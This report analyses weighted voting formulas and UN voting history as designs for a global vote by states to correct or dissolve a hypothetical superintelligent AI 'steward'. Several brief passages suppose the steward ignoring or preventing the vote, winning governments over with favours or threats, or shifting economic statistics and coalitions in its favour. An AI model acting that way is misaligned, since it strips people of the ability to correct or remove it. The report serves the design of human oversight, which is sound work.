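# Weighted voting formulas for a global vote to correct or dissolve a superintelligent AI

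## What an override vote is and how voting power is measured

In weighted voting, members cast unequal numbers of votes, and a motion passes once the votes in favour reach a fixed threshold. Shareholders vote this way at company meetings, as do governments in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) notes that bodies whose members are very unequal partners can hardly avoid it. Giving each state one vote puts Tuvalu level with India, while giving each person one vote lets a small group of populous countries outvote everyone else. The theory of weighted voting began in 1946 with the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose, who seems to have had in mind the new United Nations and the hope, common at the time, that it would grow into a world government.

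Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, helps govern the world on humanity's behalf. This report calls it the steward. An override vote is a vote by states to correct or dissolve the steward, a power that people have kept for themselves. Such a vote has no precedent, and very few authors have written directly about how to divide the votes among states. The available formulas come from bodies that lend money, pass laws or run satellites. Their founders did not have a steward in mind, so applying the formulas to one takes inference and arithmetic.

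### The steward and the two errors

The published work closest to this scenario is *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Whoever builds AGI first must decide which constitution to align it to, meaning the document that sets out how the system should behave. The obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have the final say on unclear points in the constitution and on proposed changes to it. If the system then develops quickly into a superintelligence, the board ends up with something close to a world government. Forethought claims only that this is likely enough to take seriously, and that it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is.

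An override vote works only if the steward abides by the result. If the steward can ignore the count or prevent it, the choice of weights doesn't matter. Developers already want something like this deference from their systems. Anthropic, for example, asks its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". That wording leaves open what the company would ask of a later, far more capable system such as a steward.

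Correcting the steward means changing its goals, rules or powers while it stays in place. For example, states might remove its control of the electricity grid or rewrite the rule by which it allocates a scarce medicine. Dissolving the steward means ending its role. States can follow a bad correction with a better one, but dissolution is harder to reverse, because the steward may by then be running things that nobody else knows how to run, and another authority must take over at once. States must also settle on the text of a correction, and those that agree something is wrong may still disagree about the remedy. Dissolution is a yes-or-no vote, which is the kind that nearly all of the theory of voting power deals with, so the theory fits dissolution better than correction.

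Voters can mistakenly remove a sound steward, losing whatever it was doing well, or keep a failed one. Making removal easier makes the first mistake more likely and the second less likely. Much also depends on the default, which is what happens if the vote fails or never takes place. In the simplest design the steward stays in place, so it benefits from deadlock among the states.

The authority to correct or dissolve a steward could go to states, the company that built it, a single government, a court or panel of experts, or the world's population in a referendum. Forethought argues against relying on the company because corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore the board and become a dictator. It also argues that sharing real control among several governments is safer than giving it to one, because the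 others can oppose a government that turns authoritarian. States also command the police, armies and power stations that might be needed to dissolve a steward, though this advantage shrinks as the steward takes over more of them. A vote of states has the further practical advantage that many working models of it exist. These advantages don't make states good judges of whether a steward has failed, or settle which states should vote. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to the whole world, partly because it doubts that the United States would give up so much power to a global democracy.

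### Three states, eight coalitions

Those models assign weights differently, but comparing them by their weights alone can be very misleading. The American lawyer John Banzhaf made this point in his 1965 article *Weighted voting doesn't work*, and the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, became the standard example. In the version given in Lumen Learning's teaching text *Weighted Voting*, the county gave six districts 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes in proportion to population. A majority of those 115 votes is 58. Any two of the three largest districts reach it, but any one of them together with all three small ones has at most 56. North Hempstead, with 21 votes, could therefore never change an outcome. Neither could Luxembourg in the council of the early European Community. New York's courts accepted Banzhaf's measure of voting power, according to Walther's *An Analysis of Weighted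 Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*, although American courts later ruled out weighted voting in various kinds of local election.

A smaller board might have three states, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a threshold of 51. Each state votes yes or no on a motion to dissolve the steward, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes of the roll call. In the theory, a coalition is any set of members who vote yes, whether or not they agreed on anything beforehand. A coalition S wins if the weights wᵢ of its members add up to at least the threshold T. A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without that member.

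| Voting yes | Votes | Motion | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | fails | |
| A | 50 | fails | |
| B | 49 | fails | |
| C | 1 | fails | |
| A and B | 99 | passes | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | passes | A, C |
| B and C | 50 | fails | |
| A, B and C | 100 | passes | A |

B has forty-nine times the weight of C but the same power. Either one can supply the vote that A lacks, and neither can win without A, because B and C together fall one vote short.

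Banzhaf's method turns this into numbers by counting. Write ηᵢ for the number of coalitions in which member i is critical. Here A scores 3, B scores 1 and C scores 1. The Banzhaf index is each member's share of the total:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

With five critical positions in all, A gets 3/5, B gets 1/5 and C gets 1/5.

An absolute measure instead divides ηᵢ by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the other members of an n-member body can vote, so ψᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹. On this board, ψ is 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. This is the probability that a state's vote decides the outcome if the other two vote by coin toss. Penrose had reached the same quantity in a different way in 1946, by asking how often a member ends up on the winning side. A does so in 7 of the 8 possible combinations of votes, and B and C each do so in 5. Because a member with no influence is still on the winning side half the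 time by chance, Penrose doubled the frequency and subtracted one in his later version. This gives 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 3/4 for A and 2 × 5/8 − 1 = 1/4 for B and C.

The absolute figure matters whenever someone compares one rule with another, which is what choosing a formula for an override vote comes down to. Leave the weights of 50, 49 and 1 alone and change only the threshold:

| Threshold | Winning coalitions | ψ for A, B, C | Banzhaf index for A, B, C |
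|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 of 8 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 52 to 99 | 2 of 8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 100 | 1 of 8 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Raising the threshold by a single vote, from 51 to 52, removes C's influence and doubles B's. Requiring unanimity raises C's Banzhaf index from its original 1/5 to 1/3, but C's chance of deciding the outcome is 1/4 under both rules. C has a larger share of the total power only because A's power has fallen sharply. Felsenthal and Machover warn against mistaking a larger share for more power, and admit that they once made this mistake themselves. The threshold is therefore as much a part of the formula as the weights are. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, applies this idea to the IMF. Because governments find it hard to renegotiate weights, she asks which threshold would bring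 power closest to the existing weights.

### Orders of joining, and the question of spoils

Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed a different count eleven years before Banzhaf, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. They worried that the mathematics of a voting system could hide a bias its designers neither intended nor suspected, and they used game theory to find it. Their method considers every order in which members could join in support of a motion and, for each order, credits the member who completes the winning coalition.

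Three states can line up in six orders. In the order A, B, C it is B who completes the coalition, and in A, C, B it is C. In the remaining four (B, A, C; B, C, A; C, A, B; C, B, A) it is A. So A gets 4/6, or 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. In symbols, for each coalition S in which member i is critical, let s be its number of members. Then

φᵢ = sum over those coalitions of (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!

The fraction is the share of all orders in which the other s − 1 members of the coalition come first, then i, then everyone else. For A, the sum is 1/6 for the pair with B, plus 1/6 for the pair with C, plus 2/6 for all three together, which equals 2/3.

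The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices nearly agree on a board of three, but they can differ widely in a body that looks a little like the world. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, call them comparable but not equivalent. Petróczy considers one large voter with 20 per cent of the weight and many equal small voters who share the rest, with a threshold of 50 per cent. With 50 small voters, the large voter has a Banzhaf index of about 48 per cent and a Shapley-Shubik index of about 25 per cent. With 200 small voters, close to the number of states in the world, the figures are about 98 and 25 per cent.

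If 200 small voters toss coins, their yes votes add up to around 40 per cent of the weight, half of the 80 per cent they hold, so the big voter's 20 per cent settles almost every vote. In the count by orders, the big voter is equally likely to arrive at any point in the queue and completes the coalition only if the small voters ahead of it hold between 30 and 50 per cent of the weight. That range is a quarter of the small voters' 80 per cent, so the big voter is decisive in about a quarter of the orders. No actual distribution of weights among states is this tidy, but a designer who wanted to know how much power a 20 per cent share would give the largest state could get "nearly all of it" from one respectable formula and "a quarter" from the other.

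Choosing between them depends on what voting power means. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace decades of confusion to two separate ideas that shared that name. Penrose and Banzhaf meant a member's influence over whether a motion passes, while Shapley and Shubik meant a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. The sociologist James Coleman objected to the second idea in 1971. He wrote that in most collective decisions there is no "division of the spoils among the winners", because a body acts or fails to act and the consequences fall on everyone.

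Dissolving a steward looks like Coleman's case, because every state would live without the steward however it voted, and the winners would have nothing to divide. The influence measures also work under a secret ballot, whereas the prize reading assumes binding pacts, which no one could check if votes were secret. That may matter if small states fear the displeasure of the superintelligence they are voting on. Correction is less clear, because a bare majority could use a motion on how the steward allocates food, energy or computing power to give itself a larger share. For that sort of motion, the Shapley-Shubik index measures something worth knowing, even though Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can give the prize idea a fully consistent mathematical form.

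### Power to act, to prevent and to initiate

Coleman also proposed his own measures, which are the most useful ones for an override vote. The first is a body's power to act, which is the share of all possible coalitions that win, or ω / 2ⁿ, where ω is the number of winning coalitions. For the board of three, it is 3/8. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), which preceded the 1971 chapter of the same title, Coleman applied this measure to the United Nations Security Council and found that the Council was nearly unable to act from the start, and even less able after it grew.

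One can reproduce the pattern with a simple count. The original Council had eleven members, five of them with a veto, and needed seven votes to pass a resolution. If an abstention counts as a no, 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions could pass one, or 2.8 per cent. After the enlargement of 1965, to fifteen members and nine votes, the figure fell to 848 of 32,768, or 2.6 per cent. In practice the Council can pass resolutions more easily than this, because a permanent member's abstention does not block them. Felsenthal and Machover found that almost all scholars of voting power had misstated this rule. An override charter would need to state clearly how abstentions count, since a state may prefer to stay away from a vote against the steward.

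Coleman split an individual member's power into two measures. The power to prevent action, ηᵢ / ω, is the chance that a member could have stopped a motion, given that it passed. The power to initiate action, ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − ω), is the chance that a member could have carried a motion by switching to yes, given that it failed. On the board of three, 3 coalitions win and 5 lose.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
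| Weight | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Power to prevent | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

(The last row matches the Banzhaf row only because this board happens to have five losing coalitions and five critical positions.) The absolute measure ψ is the harmonic mean of the two Coleman figures, which for A are 1 and 3/5, giving 3/4. Averaging hides the two separate figures, which are what one most wants to know here.

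Each power corresponds to one of the two errors. A state that believes a sound steward is about to be removed needs the power to prevent. A state convinced that the steward has failed, while others hesitate, needs the power to initiate. On this board, A can veto every override. If A's government is mistaken, or if the steward has won it over with favours or threats, B and C can muster only 50 votes and the failed steward stays. B and C can each turn a losing motion into a winning one in only one case of five, when A alone has voted yes. Coleman's figure of 1 for A's power to prevent shows that A is a single point of failure, which a designer could miss by looking only at the Banzhaf index, where A's three-fifths of the power might seem lopsided but tolerable.

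If the veto is removed by giving the three states equal weights and requiring a simple majority, 4 of the 8 coalitions win. The board then acts more readily and no state can block the other two, but it can also dissolve a sound steward over the objection of the one state that is right. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to make one error than the other, dissolving a sound steward or failing to act against an unsound one, and on who is likely to know which kind of steward it is.

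The default outcome can reverse these powers. Suppose the steward serves a fixed term and the board of 50, 49 and 1, with the same threshold, votes on whether to renew the term. Five of the eight coalitions can then end the steward's role by voting against renewal, and A's power to prevent action becomes the power to end the role alone.

### Are all coalitions equally likely?

The Banzhaf and Coleman measures treat every coalition as equally probable. But real governments have allies, trade partners and grudges, and some would vote against almost anything a rival proposed. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis, and the practitioner Moberg, objected on these grounds to using power indices for the European Union. They argued that the measures leave out what we know about how members behave, and the long bargaining that usually settles a matter before anyone votes. The philosopher Max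 Albert went further and rejected the underlying principle that a person with no information should treat all cases as equally likely.

Felsenthal and Machover reply to Albert that the principle leads to contradictions when there are infinitely many cases, but is safe for an assembly of n members, which can divide in exactly 2ⁿ clearly distinct ways. They accept the practical critics' description but deny that it matters. Someone writing a constitution wants to know how much power the rule itself gives each member, apart from what diplomacy, wealth or friendship may add later. Finding out requires stepping behind what they call a "veil of ignorance" and ignoring who usually sides with whom. They compare this to equality before the law, which does not mean that all citizens are equally successful in court. They also reply that governments bargain with an awareness of how a vote under the formal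 rule would go. Coleman had already said that his figures were a useful input to predictions of behaviour, but not a basis for them.

The reply works for comparing formulas, and most comparisons that an override charter calls for are between formulas. The board of three shows the reply's limits. Suppose C depends on A for its defence and always votes as A does. Then A controls 51 votes and decides everything, and B's 49 votes have no effect. Suppose instead that B and C always vote together. The pair can then block any motion, and A's chance of deciding the outcome drops from 3/4 to 1/2. The indices are the same in both cases because they depend only on the voting rule.

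How much that should trouble a designer depends on how long the charter will last. Felsenthal and Machover accept that people can often foresee alignments in the short term, but their argument concerns the long term, when neither the issues nor the alliances are predictable. Forethought, however, wants the first arrangement over a powerful AI to be explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. The shorter the term, the weaker the argument from unpredictability, and over five or ten years the founders would know most of the alliances that matter.

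In an override vote, all the states would be judging the same steward, so they would tend to be alarmed together if it failed badly. Alliances don't capture this. A simple model gives every state the same chance p of voting to dissolve, near 0 in good times and near 1 after a catastrophe, and treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand. Straffin showed in 1977 that a member's chance of deciding the outcome is then its Shapley-Shubik index, even though there is no prize to divide. A decides unless B and C both vote no, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and averages to 2/3. B decides when A votes yes and C votes no, which averages to 1/6. Felsenthal and Machover object, correctly, that the model makes voters identical, so it no longer describes the rule alone.

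For a steward, though, the assumption of shared alarm seems more realistic than that of independent coin tosses. It raises the chance that a motion passes from 3/8 to 5/12. Neither number is a forecast, because p would be near zero while the steward gave most states no cause for complaint. At p = 1/10, a motion to dissolve it has about a 2 per cent chance of passing.

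## One state, one vote: the UN General Assembly

The simplest way to share out votes is to give every state the same number, as the United Nations General Assembly does. All 193 member states have a seat, and Article 18 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives each of them one vote. A simple majority settles most questions, but "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting. These include recommendations on peace and security, elections to the UN's councils, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. The Assembly can add categories to this list by a simple majority.

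When all 193 members vote, 129 votes pass a two-thirds motion and 65 block it. The Assembly treats members that abstain as not voting, so a motion needs fewer yes votes when more states abstain. If 100 states vote yes or no, 67 yes votes are enough. Members that owe two full years of contributions lose their vote unless the Assembly accepts that they could not pay.

Equal weights give every state equal voting power, but how much power that is depends heavily on how the other states are assumed to vote. If every state tossed a coin, one state's vote would decide a simple-majority motion about one time in seventeen. It would decide a two-thirds motion about once in 860,000 votes, and such a motion would pass about once in 600,000, because 193 coins almost never land two-thirds heads. Under the model of shared alarm, the chance of passing is 65 in 194, or about one in three. An assembly of this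 size could plausibly remove a steward whose failure was obvious to everyone, but would have almost no chance of doing so if governments judged independently and were evenly divided.

### The bargain of 1944 and 1945

The Assembly's equal votes carry little force outside the UN. The Assembly can discuss almost anything within the Charter's scope, but as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the UN General Assembly?* explains, its work consists of making recommendations, making internal appointments and approving the budget. The Security Council makes the decisions that UN members have agreed to carry out. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and each can veto any non-procedural decision. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), powerful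 states expected a majority of weaker ones to outvote them in the Assembly, so they made sure that its resolutions would not bind anyone.

The great powers had settled most of this before the smaller states had a say. In 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drew up proposals at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. The text, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Dumbarton Oaks*, already gives each member one vote in an Assembly that makes recommendations. *United Action*, a newspaper report from that October, lists six elected seats on the Council and five permanent ones, the fifth to go to France "in due course". It adds that the governments were still considering how the Council would vote.

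The great powers had yet to agree whether one of them could vote on a dispute in which it was involved. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled on a formula at Yalta in February 1945. Procedural decisions would need any seven of the Security Council's eleven votes. All other decisions would need seven votes including those of every permanent member, except that a party to a dispute had to abstain while the Council was trying to settle it peacefully. The American Secretary of State, Edward Stettinius, had argued for this compromise in a memorandum to Roosevelt, reproduced in the forum thread *America at war! (1941–)*. The great powers would still have to agree unanimously to the use of force, but a power involved in a dispute could not stop the Council from discussing it. Stettinius warned that Latin American and other small states would be disillusioned if a great power could block discussion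 in this way.

The seven-vote threshold was also a compromise. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, from *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union first wanted a simple majority, while Britain and China wanted two-thirds. Britain objected that under a simple majority the five permanent members would need only one more vote, leaving the elected members with little influence. Forethought credits the small countries with insisting on a high threshold, but by this account Britain and China had already pressed for one.

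At the UN's founding conference, which opened in San Francisco in April 1945, the small states mainly tried to find out how far the veto reached, rather than to abolish it. On 17 May New Zealand asked the four sponsoring governments which decisions the veto covered. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable home from the Australian delegates, reports that only Britain answered. Its representative, Alexander Cadogan, gave a personal opinion that no permanent member could block an inquiry into a dispute. The small states followed up with 22 written questions, none of them about the use of force. *Dispute Over Veto* relays a *New York Times* story whose correspondent concluded that the small states would accept a veto over force even when one of the five permanent members was the aggressor.

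The Soviet Union then claimed a much wider veto that would also cover the early stages of handling a dispute. In a later cable, Forde and Evatt reported Stettinius's answer that the United States could not sign a Charter based on that reading. The Soviets gave way within days. The sponsors' reply to the small states presented the veto as nothing new. According to minutes published by the U.S. State Department, the Chinese delegation asked for a sentence pointing out that permanent members had always had this right in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The League's Council did decide most matters by unanimity, but that rule had given its other members a veto as well, and under the new rules the elected members would have none.

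The Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, won the Assembly a wider range of subjects but failed to reduce the veto, according to Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History*. The University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* records that the smaller states also failed to win the Assembly the power to interpret the Charter. James's *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) warns against assuming that rules which now look permanent were inevitable. The quarrel over inquiries supports this, because it shows that the scope of the veto was open to argument until June. The veto over force was probably not open to argument, since Time magazine reported during the conference that the Yalta agreement itself could not be renegotiated and that the five powers were arguing only over its interpretation.

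### How few people can pass or block a motion

Population figures can be used to find the smallest share of humanity whose states could reach each of the Assembly's voting thresholds. We calculated the sums below from Worldometer's 2026 estimates, which are based on UN data, by starting with Tuvalu's 9,362 people and adding the next smallest UN member until there were enough votes. The shares are of a world population of 8.30 billion, the UN projection for July 2026 given in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

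| Outcome | States needed | People in the smallest such group | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a two-thirds motion, all 193 voting | 65 | 78.0 million | 0.94% |
| Pass a two-thirds motion, all 193 voting | 129 | 726.9 million | 8.8% |
| Pass a simple-majority motion, all 193 voting | 97 | 285.3 million | 3.4% |
| Pass a two-thirds motion, 100 voting | 67 | 85.7 million | 1.0% |

Older counts give similar figures. WFM Canada (2017), a world federalist group, put the blocking group at 1 per cent of the world's people and the passing group at just over 8 per cent. The UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* adds that the 128 least populous members produce about 11.2 per cent of the world's economic output. The ten most populous members have 57 per cent of the world's people and 5.2 per cent of the votes.

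If the steward stays in place whenever a motion fails, the governments of less than 1 per cent of humanity could keep it there against all the others. The governments of 8.8 per cent could dissolve it over the objections of the rest. These are extreme cases, and neither is likely. The 65 smallest members include Qatar, Estonia, Jamaica, Mongolia and Eritrea, and it is hard to think of an issue that would set all of them against every larger state. A steward might create one by giving every country an equal amount of something valuable. Small countries would then get far more per person than large ones and would have a common reason to keep the steward.

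### The case for equal votes

The usual justification for equal votes is sovereign equality, the principle that no state is legally subject to another, whatever its size or strength. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter makes "the sovereign equality of all its Members" the organisation's first principle, and the preamble refers to the equal rights of nations large and small. The idea mattered especially to Latin American governments, whose ambassadors discussed the "juridical equality of nations" with Stettinius in December 1944, as the U.S. State Department's *List of papers* shows. The argument applies quite well to a steward, because Bhutan would give up as much control over its own affairs as India would and so could claim an equal say in whether the arrangement continues.

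Sovereign equality doesn't uniquely support the Assembly's rule. According to Forethought, the earliest international organisations required unanimity because people believed that imposing a decision on an unwilling state violated its sovereignty. Majority voting first spread through the technical unions of the nineteenth century, whose narrow remits made governments more willing to give up their vetoes. A state outvoted 129 to 64 still has a decision imposed on it, even if every state has an equal vote. The UN Charter's drafters also considered sovereign equality compatible with giving five states a veto. Taken strictly, the principle would support a right for each state to leave the steward's authority, which no allocation of votes can provide.

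Equal votes also protect weak states. The 65 smallest states have a third of the votes, but would have under 1 per cent if votes followed population. Small states can't threaten to build a rival steward or switch off the existing one's data centres, so a vote may be the only influence they have. If the steward began to favour the powerful, the 129 least populous states could dissolve it without the support of the other 64. But the 65 smallest could also block a vote against a steward that served them well and everyone else badly.

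Another advantage is that there is no formula to manipulate. Weights based on economic size depend on national statistics, and a steward that helped run the economy could shift them by deciding where growth happened. It could not change the rule that each state has one vote. However, someone could still change the list of states. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia, two of its own republics. The UN Charter requires a recommendation from the Security Council before the Assembly can admit a member, so any permanent member can keep a new state out. An override charter would need a rule about new states, or a country could gain votes by splitting up.

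### The case against

Tuvalu's vote represents 9,362 people and India's nearly 1.48 billion, so a Tuvaluan has about 158,000 times as much voting weight as an Indian. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* objects to equal votes in an AGI project because they would give small countries disproportionate power in a way that "seems arbitrary and very non-democratic". It estimates that around 100 countries would have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. On Worldometer's figures, only 63 UN members have less than a hundredth of the American population. The count reaches about 100 if it includes territories such as Guam and Bermuda, which have no seat. The objection still holds, since 63 members are almost a third of the Assembly and two short of the number needed to block a two-thirds majority.

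Forethought counts votes per person, whereas defenders of sovereign equality treat the state as the voter, whatever its population. The strength of each position may depend on what the steward does. Equal votes for governments would be easier to defend if it mainly settled disputes between them. If it set the price of electricity or decided which patients received a scarce drug, its decisions would affect people directly, and it would be difficult to explain to an Indian patient why a Tuvaluan patient counted for so much more.

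Forethought's other, practical objection is that the United States would find a shared project less acceptable without weighted votes, and there might then be no shared project at all. There is some historical support for this objection. Forethought notes that the International Trade Organization, planned in the 1940s, was never established because its votes were not weighted in favour of Western powers. The same governments accepted equal votes in the GATT, the trade agreement that survived from the plan, because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and members could easily withdraw. The United States later stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, where it had wanted weighted votes. Forethought would also fix the weights in advance, for reasons related to population growth.

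The World Health Organization and CERN, the European physics laboratory, are counterexamples. Both give their members equal votes, although outside observers pressed CERN to adopt weighting. Forethought describes its survey as a rough, informal review that took about twenty hours and relied heavily on conversations with language models, so it suggests a pattern more than it proves one. The pattern still makes sense, because powerful states have accepted equal votes where they could ignore the decisions, leave without much loss, or live with the result because the subject was narrow. None of these conditions holds for a steward that helps run the world.

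### An override body that copied the Assembly

An override vote has to bind the steward, but most Assembly votes are not binding. A body modeled exactly on the Assembly could only recommend ending the steward's role, and the steward, or whoever controlled it, would decide whether to comply. Making votes binding under the Assembly's voting rule would require powerful states to concede more than they did in 1945, when they accepted the rule only because most votes would not be binding.

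The Assembly's equal votes might have some force without a new treaty on binding decisions, because the Assembly has authority over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, and Article 22 allows it to set up subsidiary organs. If states created the steward as one of these organs, ending its role would probably count as an internal UN matter, and the Assembly could also refuse to fund it. This would work only if the powerful states had agreed to put the steward under the Assembly in the first place, and only while the steward still depended on money from governments.

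The procedural rules would also need care. A simple majority can add to the list of important questions, so 97 states could decide that corrections of the steward need two-thirds. Between annual sessions, the Assembly meets only if the Security Council or a majority of members asks for it, so 65 alarmed governments could not call a vote on their own. And while the Council is dealing with a dispute, Article 12 prevents the Assembly from making recommendations about it unless the Council asks. If an override charter kept both bodies and this rule, the Council could block a motion in the Assembly by keeping the matter on its own agenda.

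### An override body that copied the Council

The Security Council has the powers that the Assembly lacks. Members must carry out its decisions, and under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter it can order them to cut off trade and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and then to use armed force. These measures were designed for use against hostile governments, but states might need most of them to shut down an AI steward that refused to step down.

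The Security Council's veto would let France, with 0.8 per cent of humanity, keep a failed steward in place by itself. Blocking a decision in the Assembly takes 65 states, and the 65 smallest have a slightly larger share of humanity than France. Any seven of the Council's ten elected members can also block a decision together. Passing one requires the consent, or at least the abstention, of all five permanent members, whose people make up 24.6 per cent of humanity, nearly three times the minimum share needed in the Assembly. Forethought describes the Council as normally gridlocked, which fits Coleman's finding that it has little power to act. If the steward's mandate ended unless the Council renewed it, any permanent member could end it alone.

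The best argument for such a veto is the one that persuaded the great powers in 1945. A vote to use force against one of them could have started a war, so they preferred a rule that would make the vote fail. Dissolving a steward against the will of the state that housed its computers might carry the same danger. But the veto would then belong to the state most likely to benefit from the steward and excuse its faults. The Yalta formula offers a partial remedy, in which a host state could lose its vote on whether to investigate the steward but keep its vote on whether to dissolve it. A charter would have to draw this line precisely, because the governments that wrote the formula could not agree on what it covered when they met at San Francisco four months later.

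Whoever received a veto would probably keep it. An American draft of 1944, in the U.S. State Department's papers, would have let the Assembly change the Council's membership by a two-thirds vote only if every permanent member agreed. The Charter's amendment rule is similar. According to *Basic Facts about the United Nations*, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly's members and then ratification by two-thirds of all members, including the five permanent ones. Members have changed the Council's size only once, when they enlarged it in 1965. *Three-phased approach towards charter amendment* reports that the Assembly decided in November 1998 that any Council reform would need the votes of two-thirds of all Assembly members, so an absent state in effect votes no. Most governments agreed even then that the Council no longer reflected the world.

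World leaders discussed UN reform again at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Forethought's survey, published in January 2026, describes the Security Council as its 1965 enlargement left it. Article 23 of the UN Charter still lists the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991, as a permanent member.

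## Votes by population and Penrose's square-root rule

An alternative to the General Assembly's equal votes is to give states votes in proportion to their populations. On Worldometer's estimates for 2026, India would have 17.8 per cent of the votes, China 17.0 per cent, the United States 4.2 per cent and Tuvalu about 0.0001 per cent.

If votes were proportional to population, seven states (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) would together have 51 per cent of the votes and could dissolve the steward by a simple majority against the wishes of the other 186. India and China alone would have nearly 35 per cent, enough to block any motion that needs two-thirds, so under that threshold a steward could stay in place by keeping only those two governments content. In the Assembly, blocking a two-thirds motion takes at least 65 states.

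Population weights reflect where people live, but they can still produce a result that most people oppose, because each government casts all of its votes the same way. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) gives an invented example from the Council of Ministers of the European Union (EU), where one minister speaks for each country. Most people in Malta favour a proposal, Italians split 30 million to 29 million in favour, and all 43 million Spaniards are against. If each minister follows the national majority, Malta and Italy vote yes with the weight of about 59 million people and defeat Spain, although 72 million people oppose the proposal and fewer than 31 million support it.

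The same thing could happen on a larger scale in an override vote. If 700 million Indians wanted to dissolve the steward and a slightly larger number wanted to keep it, India's government would cast its whole 17.8 per cent for keeping it. Those 700 million are almost as many people as live in the 129 smallest UN members combined.

A charter could avoid this by letting each state split its votes according to national opinion. That would require a trustworthy referendum in every country, which amounts to a world referendum counted by the states. As long as each government gives a single yes or no, the charter's designer has to decide how much weight that answer gets.

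### Penrose's derivation

Lionel Penrose worked out an answer in 1946. According to *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012), he was the first to formally treat the aim of giving every citizen equal influence over collective decisions. He proposed his rule for the UN General Assembly, according to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover, 2007). The Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for his working papers, *Statistics of Elections*, lists a piece called "Equitable voting in the United Nations".

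Penrose calculated a citizen's influence on the assembly's decision as the product of two probabilities. The first is the chance that her vote settles her country's decision, and the second is the chance that her country's vote settles the assembly's decision.

For the first part, imagine that every country holds a referendum on dissolving the steward. Let N people vote in one of them, and let N be an odd number, 2j + 1. One person's vote changes the result only if the other 2j people split evenly, j for and j against. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, independently of everyone else, the probability of an even split is

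(2j)! / (j! × j!) × (1/2)²ʲ

With three voters this is 1/2, with five it is 3/8, and with 101 it is about 8 per cent. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation for factorials reduces the expression to 1/√(πj). Since N is roughly 2j, each voter's chance of being decisive is

about √(2 / (πN)).

This formula also yields the one chance in seventeen that a state would have of deciding a simple-majority vote among 193 coin-tossing states.

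A voter's chance of being decisive falls more slowly than the population rises. In a country with four times as many voters, each voter is half as likely to be decisive. If each person votes by coin toss, the number of yes votes typically differs from half the total by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of voters. The likely results therefore cover twice as wide a range in the larger country, which makes a tie half as likely.

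If a citizen's chance of deciding her country's vote shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the country's population, the country's voting power in the assembly must grow as √N to give citizens of every country the same chance of deciding the global vote.

China has 1,412.9 million people, about four times as many as the United States, which has 349.0 million. If we count everyone as a voter, which simplifies the numbers without changing the ratios much, a Chinese citizen has one chance in 47,100 of deciding the national vote and an American has one in 23,400. China therefore needs about twice the voting power of the United States for their citizens to have equal influence. Four times the power would give each Chinese citizen twice the influence of an American, and equal power would give them half.

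The table gives Tuvalu one vote under both formulas, to make the difference easier to see.

| State | People in 2026 | One person's chance of deciding the national vote | Votes by population | Votes by square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,476.6 million | 1 in 48,200 | 157,725 | 397 |
| China | 1,412.9 million | 1 in 47,100 | 150,920 | 388 |
| United States | 349.0 million | 1 in 23,400 | 37,282 | 193 |
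| Tuvalu | 9,362 | 1 in 121 | 1 | 1 |

The table also weakens the case against equal votes. A Tuvaluan has about 158,000 times the voting weight of an Indian in the General Assembly, but only about 400 times the influence by Penrose's measure, because a voter's chance of deciding a national vote falls with the square root of the population rather than in proportion to it.

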